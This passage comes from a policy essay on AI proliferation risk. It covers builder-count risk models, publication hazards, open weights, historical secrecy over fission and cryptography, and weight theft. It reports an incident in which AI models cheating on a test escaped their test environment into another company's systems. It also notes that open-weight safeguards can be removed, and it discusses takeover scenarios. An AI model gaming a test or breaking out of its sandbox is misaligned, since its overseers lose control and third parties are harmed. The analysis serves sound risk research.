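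The same 5,000 builders can thus mean near-certain disaster or a fairly small risk, depending on p. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. One in a million is over 8,000 people worldwide, but at that rate a random group of 5,000 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one of them. Premise 5 is therefore much more worrying for something that everybody can use than for something that a few thousand teams can build. For an open-weight model, n is the number of people who can run and alter it, which is far larger than the number who could have trained it.

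#### When nobody knows p

Putting a single best guess for p into the formula can be misleading. If p could be anything from one in 100 million to one in 100, with every order of magnitude equally likely, its average value is about 0.0007. Using that average, the formula gives a yearly risk of 97% for 5,000 builders. Calculating the risk for each possible p and averaging the results gives only 32%, because a few high values pull up the average p, and p is usually far below it.

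On these assumptions, halving the number of builders from 5,000 to 2,500 reduces the risk from 32% to 27%, while a tenfold increase to 50,000 builders raises it to 49%. Cutting the number to five reduces the risk to 0.4%. So modest limits on who can build would reduce the risk only slightly. Keeping a technology within a handful of organisations would reduce it much more, but may not be possible.

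Bostrom reaches a similar result about motives, estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so one attacker might be enough or it might take thousands. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one.

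#### Builders who are not independent

The formula also assumes that builders fail independently. In practice, many builders start from the same few open-weight models and use the same training code, so they share flaws. In the extreme case, either all of them fail or none do. With p at one in 1,000, the yearly risk would then be 0.1% however many builders there were, but a failure would involve thousands of systems at once. The actual risk is presumably between 0.1% and the 99.3% in the table.

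Builders also react to one another. Bostrom expects that after one person had destroyed a city, others would be more likely to think of doing it, which would raise p for everyone else. But a disaster or a near miss could also lower p by persuading governments to impose controls they had previously rejected. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

### When a follower's weaker system is dangerous enough

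Part of what determines p is how capable the builder's system is. It helps to break p into three factors:

p = a × b × c.

Here a is the probability that a builder attempts an attack or loses control of a system in a given year, b is the probability that the system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and c is the probability that defences fail. If a is one in 10,000 and b and c are each one in ten, their product, p, is one in a million.

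For a model like GPT-2, b is practically zero, so it makes no difference that thousands of hobbyists can train one. For human-level AI, b could be high for every builder. The difficult cases are in between, where a follower has a system that was at the frontier a year or two ago.

Biology is the most worrying of these cases, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after the leading developers have built better ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei reports that mid-2025 measurements at his company, Anthropic, suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He thought that without safeguards, models were approaching the point where someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, could complete the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

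Anthropic put extra safeguards on those models, but users can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model. If open-weight models trail in biology by only months, as they do on most tests, people can now download models about as capable as the ones that worried Amodei. To carry out an attack, they would still need materials and some laboratory skill.

The harm from hacking depends more on how capable attackers are relative to defenders. A model that finds flaws in software is less useful to a criminal once a better model has found the same flaws and the owners have repaired them. Amodei considers cyberattacks less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and sees at least some hope that defence can keep up if companies and governments invest in it.

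### Malice and carelessness

A builder can cause a catastrophe on purpose or by mistake. In a 2016 paper, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy considered how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI. Most builders don't want a catastrophe, but they may overlook a danger or take a risk that others would refuse.

#### When ability and motive separate

The risk from malice depends on who the additional builders are. Amodei argues that ability and the wish to kill may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill strangers. If an AI model could guide anyone through the work, an unstable person with no training would have the same ability as the molecular biologist. The next million people able to do it would then be more dangerous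 on average than the first thousand, so a calculation that keeps p constant would understate how fast the risk grows.

Amodei also offers what he considers the best objection to his own argument. Even with AI help, an attack might take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not manage. It might infect the attacker, it would be hard to aim at particular victims, and it does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he thinks a small chance, added up over millions of people and several years, makes a serious risk, and that ideological terrorists may have the patience that loners lack.

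This argument is mainly about people who use AI, because the cost and effort of training a large model probably keep many of the people he has in mind from building one.

#### Well-meaning builders

Anyone can be careless, including experts with ordinary motives. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because, according to Bostrom, they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A rich state with excellent physicists made this mistake, so restricting a technology to experts does not remove the risk.

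Having more builders can raise the risk even when they all want the same good outcome. Suppose that releasing a certain system would be a serious mistake, and that each developer who could release it has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of wrongly judging it safe. The chance of a release is 5% with one developer, 40% with ten, and 99.4% with 100, because the most optimistic developer can release the system alone. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If the same 100 developers decided by majority vote, they would almost never release the system.

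The example assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If they read the same test results and trust the same experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the curse is weaker. Talking to one another before acting also helps, and ten developers can do this more easily than 10,000.

Malice and carelessness call for different remedies. A cheap, public method of making AI safe would protect against most careless builders, who would have good reason to use it, but it would not stop someone who wants to cause harm. If safe AI stays much harder to build than unsafe AI, as in Bergal's scenario, even well-meaning builders may be tempted to skip the safety measures.

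### Whether society adapts

A year after Joy's essay, Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that he had overlooked the society around the technology. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Costs, technical problems, protest and regulation had held nuclear power back.

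Genetically modified crops were a more recent example. In the late 1990s they seemed unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Within a few years, protesters, regulators and consumers had forced companies to retreat. One firm, Aventis CropScience, earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up in other crops. Brown and Duguid conclude that technology and society shape each other. They consider this the best hope, though not a guarantee of safety.

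The paper's examples are mostly about companies that needed customers, licences or public money. A boycott that could ruin a seed company would not affect someone who alters a downloaded model at home and sells nothing. The paper's scepticism about forecasts also applies to predictions that a technology won't arrive. It gave computers that understand ordinary language as an example of something always said to be coming soon, and people now talk to such computers every day.

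Society can still make an attack harder at other points, for example by checking who buys dangerous materials, but it may be slow to do so. Amodei mentions an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu virus. When he wrote, no federal rule required American suppliers to screen their orders.

More builders can also mean more people working on protection. The physicist Frank Wilczek, in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, observes that the great majority of scientists and engineers do not want to contribute to a catastrophe. He thinks democratic institutions and the open exchange of information can turn their good intentions into effective action. In the formula, this would reduce p for everyone as n grows. Where one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, p would have to fall at least as fast as n rises to keep the risk from growing,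 which would be difficult to achieve.

### Whether stronger systems can protect everyone

The performance effect usually lets the leaders stay ahead of their followers. They could use this lead to find software flaws, detect outbreaks or develop vaccines before a weaker system does much damage. Of the three factors, c falls and b rises.

Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic describes when it would be enough for most builders to be careful. This requires that many safe AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones, and that the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. Builders can then copy one another's successes, and laws can penalise the careless ones. But if a single hostile AI can destroy humanity despite all the safe ones, and nobody can stop people from building more AIs, every builder has to succeed every time. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a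 deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He thinks the two conditions are unlikely to occur together, because an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity could probably also stop others from being built.

He also doubts that defence will usually keep up, since attack tends to need less sophisticated technology. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, people used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. These examples are selective, as vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox. But that came after a long delay, and even a few months could be disastrous in an epidemic. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads by itself, while governments have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people.

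Yudkowsky thought it most likely that the first AI to pass some threshold would decide the outcome for everyone, for example by improving itself within weeks. In that case the formula doesn't apply, because later builders don't matter. If 10% of builders are careless and each builder is equally likely to come first, the risk is 10% whether there are five builders or 5,000. More builders would add to the danger only if they made the race more hurried or if the newcomers were more careless than the rest, which is the kind of danger Byrnes fears.

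### Whether the largest developers are the greater danger

Builders differ, so a more general version of the formula multiplies each one's chance of avoiding a catastrophe:

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose five leading developers each pose a 1% risk per year, because their systems are the most powerful, and 5,000 small builders each pose a yearly risk of one in a million. The total yearly risk is 5.4%. Removing all the small builders would reduce it only to 4.9%, so nearly all of the risk comes from the leaders. But if each small builder's risk is one in 10,000, the total is 42%, and most of it comes from the small builders.

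There are good reasons to take the risk from the leading developers seriously. Bostrom describes a race in which the leader must either launch an AI before it is safe or give up the lead to someone willing to take more risk. This can happen with only two competitors. Amodei says people should probably worry substantially more about large actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it for destruction. He ranks China's government as the greatest concern, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. His ranking may partly reflect his position as head of an American company that competes with Chinese developers.

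A defender of premise 5 can reply that both dangers exist and that thousands of small builders still add to the total danger. A government can also inspect five companies much more easily than 5,000 groups, and the leading companies' discoveries soon reach others.

More builders may reduce the risk that one of them seizes power, though. If only one country or company had very powerful AI, it might be impossible to resist, and Amodei argues that only others with comparable AI could counter it. He warns that each power could still use its AI to repress its own people. Having several builders instead of one might therefore reduce the danger of domination, but having thousands would reduce it little further and would give many more people access to destructive tools.

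## Whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing AI research may not do net harm, even if more builders mean more danger, because defenders read the same papers as attackers and some attackers would find the knowledge without the papers. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a way to weigh these effects. They looked mainly at deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. Because of those benefits, a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

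### What each side gains

Publishing research helps attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could do the work themselves, but many other attackers lack that talent.

Researchers often say that holding a paper back is pointless because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The two approaches can lead to quite different decisions. Cottier estimated that someone else would have made the discoveries behind GPT-3 within about six months, so OpenAI could have delayed attackers by only about that long if it had withheld them. If the other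 group had withheld them too, the delay might have been much longer.

Published research helps attackers only if they come across it, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. Sometimes a published program is enough by itself, but other research takes a large investment to use. Research on defence can also help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works can look for ways around it.

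Publishing AI research most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps skilled teams that had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled teams, and model weights help people who cannot pay for training.

Defenders likewise gain only if they learn something new and can use it. A warning about a hidden weakness may be very valuable, but defenders already know about obvious misuses. Someone also has to find a fix, which may not exist or may be hard to distribute. A website's owner can repair it for all users at once. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

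### A software flaw and a cheaper training method

Shevlane and Dafoe use these factors to explain why publishing software flaws often improves security. They do not discuss training methods, but the same factors apply. For example, researchers might find a way to train any language model with half the compute.

| Question | A flaw in a common program | A method that halves training compute |
|---|---|---|
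| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might; most criminals would not |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once someone publishes working attack code | Only with chips, data and some skill |
| What do defenders learn? | What to repair | How to train their own models more cheaply |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, within weeks | Not for the method itself, only for particular misuses |
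| Can the fix spread? | Yes, through automatic updates | It varies, and can take years |

Publishing a software flaw clearly helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a repair. Publishing an AI training method is harder to judge. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that plans for a uranium centrifuge do not help anyone build a better bunker. A training method is less one-sided, because a bank could use it to train a model that detects fraud. But the bank would have to pay for the training and install the model, which may not stop every attack.

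If a paper described a method that halved the cost of training, most of the gain would go to companies and states that have a few thousand chips but weak research. Hobbyists still could not afford a large run, and the leading companies might already have found the method. If training costs were already halving every six months, the method would let a follower reach any given level of capability about six months sooner. The harm from one such method seems modest, but ten would cut the cost about a thousandfold if their savings multiplied.

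Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a whole line of research rather than a single paper. In 2019 some people argued that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because users could hardly control what it wrote, but other researchers soon built models that wrote an article to fit a given headline.

The argument against publishing is strongest for the missing idea that Byrnes expects to lead to human-level AI. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases: knowledge that only a handful of scientists could discover, and knowledge that almost anyone can apply. If Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card is enough for human-level AI, the missing idea would eventually fit both descriptions. Publishing it would help nearly everyone who wanted to misuse it, and nobody knows of a reliable defence against a hostile superintelligence.

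### Habits borrowed from computer security

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics also drew on computer security. A University of Washington team had built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that others could study the threat. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that knowing the attack helps defenders prepare. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who replicated GPT-2, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several.

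Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments make sense for software because programmers can usually fix it quickly. Attacks that use AI often exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People routinely recognise one another by voice, and would find it hard to stop because of a few fraudulent calls.

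Automatic detection may not solve the problem either. When the Grover team used a detector to remove the generated texts it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Companies such as Facebook would have to build many of the defences, but they employ enough AI researchers to make the relevant discoveries themselves, so publication helps them less than it helps a poorly equipped attacker.

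Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on comparisons between fields and had no measurements to support it.

One important kind of misuse has since moved closer to computer security, because AI models now find software flaws that programmers can repair. In August 2026 Z.ai adopted something like the old custom with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported that the company would give selected partners access about two weeks before releasing the model publicly. Two weeks may be enough to repair one known flaw, but people can keep using a downloaded model to find new ones for years.

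### Bostrom on openness and the race to build AI

Shevlane and Dafoe ask who gains from a piece of knowledge. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asks how openness changes competition between developers.

Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is good in the short term, because existing techniques spread faster and cost users less. The effect is less certain over a somewhat longer period, since a law or custom that forced companies to share everything might reduce their profits and so their spending on research. A company that chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress, which Bostrom expects to be beneficial on balance, despite military uses and surveillance.

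His long-term worry is about the last stage before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer far ahead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

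Open-weight models are already only about four months behind the leading ones, so a company that paused for six months could expect an equally good model to be available for anyone to download before it resumed. The lead is this short even though the leading companies publish few of their methods, which suggests that secrecy about methods is not enough to give them the time Bostrom wanted.

Openness also makes it less likely that one developer keeps the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom finds an exception when there is a hardware overhang and only one idea is missing. Large organisations have a strong advantage when each developer has to make every discovery alone. If research is open, the winner may only have to add one insight to what everybody knows, and a small group has a fair chance of finding it. Under the conditions assumed in the argument about open knowledge, openness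 could let a small group take control.

His verdict depends on what developers share:

- Methods and code: helpful now, but risky near the end of the race because sharing them makes the race closer.
- Safety techniques: good in both the short and the long term, as long as they do not reveal too much else.
- Capabilities and forecasts: mixed, because society can prepare better but rivals may race harder.
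- Goals and governance: generally good, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to hurry.

Bostrom notes that a developer could start out open and close later, which would bring the early benefits without most of the later danger. But if the developer can withdraw its promise of openness, that promise doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI began with openness as part of its public identity and later stopped publishing most of its methods.

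### Marginal risk

In recent years the debate has shifted from papers to model weights, which take much less skill to use. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what closed models or older tools allow. For example, a model that repeats facts about viruses from Wikipedia adds hardly any marginal risk.

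To estimate the marginal risk of open models, an analyst describes the attack and the likely attackers, then works out how much risk and what defences would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence that open models increase the risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

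The marginal risk of open models varied greatly between misuses. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open image generator to a particular victim and run it on a phone or laptop, while a company with a closed model could at least try to block such requests. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and the researchers knew of no one who had successfully used an open model for this.

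That judgement is now out of date. In June 2026 a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Two months later its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders can use the model too, so the score does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more. But Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which is less certain when anyone can download a model this good.

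Testing a model with its safeguards on can also understate how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend measuring what a well-equipped attacker could get from the model after altering it. Only one skilled team has to remove the safeguards, because it can then share the altered model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

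#### Small margins that add up

Each release may add little to the risk and the total may still grow a lot. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the probability of a successful attack by 10% compared with the day before it. Afterwards the probability is

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. Every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made only a small difference. The comparison hides the growth because each new model becomes part of the "existing tools" against which people judge the next one.

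Tse and colleagues accept this objection, which also appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Their agreement is notable because some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes its weights. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar reason for asking what the whole field should do. The objection does not prove that total risk is rising, since defences can also improve between releases. To find out, someone would have to compare today's risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date, not just last month's.

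### What openness has made possible

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished its assessment 22 days later. This is only modest evidence in favour of open weights, because CAISI can also test closed models through their online services.

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, have to see the signals passing through it. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly withdraw old closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

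Tse and colleagues describe studies of open models in which researchers removed dangerous material from the training text before training. The resulting models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models given safeguards after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, since a user can still give the model the missing information. Weights alone are not enough for some research. For example, researchers need the training data to find out how a bias in it affects a model.

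Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing extreme concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. A closed model's developer alone decides what it may do and who may use it. Anyone with an open model's weights can change its behaviour or keep using it after the developer loses interest. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone, even without a signal.

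This benefit has limits. Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. And because the cassava model poses no obvious danger, it is a good argument against restricting all open models but does little to justify releasing one that is excellent at hacking.

### The dispute of summer 2026

More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 that makes the case for open models. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They add that many teams can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses, whereas outsiders might not notice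 when a closed one fails.

An incident that month was evidence for part of their argument, that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

Anthropic did not sign (Willison, 2026), and Amodei replied three days later. In the Anthropic statement, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes a ban. But he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example is again biology, where he thinks a defence would take years even in the best case.

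Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither offers measurements of whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the letter is more convincing about hacking, where defenders can find and repair the same flaws attackers would use, and Amodei is more convincing about biology, where there may be no quick fix.

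Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter also calls for rigorous testing, but the protections it proposes are tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company can wait for such harm with a closed model and then block the users responsible or withdraw the model, but if the weights are open, anyone who already has a copy can keep using it.

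## Attempts to limit the spread of AI knowledge

Even when publishing research does more harm than good, it may not be possible to prevent it. Starting in 1940, physicists largely kept research on nuclear fission out of journals for the rest of the war. The US government's attempts to restrict academic work on cryptography, which began in the late 1970s, failed.

### The silence on fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had feared since the mid-1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he and a few friends began asking laboratories outside the dictatorships to hold back their results. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the plan from their letters and telegrams. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them,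 and friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

Leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their fission results, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The group doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, and a mistaken news release made it look as if Americans had already announced a similar result. In April 1939 the group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

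By the spring of 1940 Europe was at war and physicists were more willing to withhold results. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi thought secrecy absurd but kept the result to himself when a senior colleague asked him to. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper that described, without his realising it, the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step on that route because they had not seen its connection to fission.

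Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and proposed that a committee of physicists read all papers on fission before publication. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything American journals printed on the subject, with no government involvement. Authors eventually got credit for their work. Many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in *Physical Review* in April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

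The silence may have kept Germany from building a reactor. German physicists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians are less sure, because another German physicist found the source of the error in 1941 and the army seems to have rejected pure carbon as too expensive.

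Silence can also reveal information. A blog post by JF Ptak Science Books quotes a Soviet recollection that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery about fission helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The story is third-hand, but it fits what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Breit worked under conditions that would be hard to repeat. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, few people worked on fission, and the fall of France had just made the danger obvious.

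### The failed restrictions on cryptography

Governments had little competition in cryptography until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas behind most modern encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, considered their technique classified, although it acknowledged that they had found it without using any secret material. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes the conflict that followed. In July 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's work that it might be breaking arms export law. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford could more easily defend a professor in court, but nobody was prosecuted.

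The Patent Office also issued secrecy orders. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes one on an encryption device by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, who faced two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. Another covered a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but according to an internal NSA history the bill was "dead on arrival".

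Inman then settled for a voluntary system in which authors could send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that a committee advising the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research, called even this plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose. The reviews continued for about a decade and broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

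Wallerstein had noted that the field suited such a system well because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency was competent to judge all of them. AI does not fit this description. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of the field, counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

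The NSA had more success influencing products than restricting papers. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key in a new national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Removing eight bits cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256, which made it easier for an eavesdropper to try them all. The agency also reviewed research grant applications, but it approved one from Ronald Rivest because the wording was too general to show any threat. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption systems in the world.

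The failure to contain knowledge of encryption did less harm than the NSA had feared, and probably did some good. Inman recalled that foreign governments adopted the new methods slowly. Decades later he said he would now want to know how quickly strong encryption could protect companies' data. Encryption mostly helps defenders, though, so its history is weak evidence that failing to contain more dangerous knowledge would turn out equally well.

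### Voluntary delay

AI developers have sometimes held back their own work, most famously when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than the work required, and that DeepMind published the Gopher paper nine months later. He guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before publishing and needed about three of those months to test the model and write the paper. DeepMind published twelve months after it finished training Gopher, and he again allowed three months for testing and writing.

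Delay of this kind only postpones when others learn that something works. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's publication sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by about six months, so a later paper would presumably have meant a later start for them. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published immediately. A senior OpenAI employee told another researcher that waiting was nerve-racking because a rival might publish first and take the credit. Szilard had faced the same problem with young physicists in 1939 and suggested paying them extra to stay silent.

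In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) think delaying release can make a substantial difference if people use the time to build defences. They also separate three decisions that developers tend to make together: what to release, when, and to whom. For instance, a laboratory might give security teams a detection method immediately and release the model to the public a year later. They worry that a company could cite misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself, and they suggest that outside institutions should have a say in release decisions.

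### Commercial secrecy

Companies have since become secretive, largely for commercial reasons. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing both competition and safety.

Google DeepMind followed two years later. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, the company introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the design on which Google's competitors built their own language models.

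By 2026, secrecy had become normal among frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI. The institute's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that companies' average score on a 100-point transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New scoring criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Some companies that release their models' weights also scored poorly, including DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, but IBM, which releases weights too, scored 95.

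Secrecy of this kind has not kept rivals far behind. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months, although OpenAI had hidden the method. Details of a training run also seem to be worth less than one might expect. Cottier estimates that the published settings for GPT-3, such as the learning rate, saved anyone copying the model about 8% of the compute, or roughly $440,000 for a project like Meta's. Withholding such settings would be a nuisance for a company with a large cluster and would matter little to a hobbyist, who could not afford the remaining 92% of the compute.

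Public research also continues without the leading companies. A non-profit institute publishes the data, code and weights for OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. Stanford HAI finds that, thanks to carefully selected data, this model does about as well on several tests as Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many weights. On a mathematics contest, however, an OLMo 3 model scored 78%, while the other models in the comparison scored 91% or more.

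Keeping methods private also has a drawback for safety. When a company discloses nothing about its training, outsiders have a harder time judging the risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. The transparency index covers what companies disclose about both.

### Protecting weights and methods from theft

Withholding model weights does little to limit their spread if someone can steal them. The fullest study of this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five levels of security. These range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states even when they make the theft a priority. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach the highest level.

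Weights have one advantage for the defender, which is that they are large. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. If a company limits the traffic leaving the computers that hold it to one megabyte a second, copying it out takes

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds,

or nearly twelve days, in which somebody may notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that certain actions need a second person's approval. It said that these measures were not meant to stop sophisticated state attackers.

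Methods are much harder to guard, since a good idea for training may fit in an email. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and read employees' conversations about the company's technology, but apparently did not reach its code or models. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI hardware and software to a personal account while working with Chinese start-ups. A US jury convicted him in January 2026. These are only the discovered cases, so they are weak evidence of how often theft succeeds.

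### The export rule on weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first US export rule on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with exceptions for firms from the United States and certain allied countries. The administration wanted to keep the most powerful models out of poorly secured data centres and the hands of rival states. The rule also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

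The rule exempted open-weight models. Officials judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. They also did not intend to control closed models that were less advanced than the best open one. That made sense, because there is no point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But it also meant that each new open release could reduce the number of models the rule covered, and American officials had no control over releases in China.

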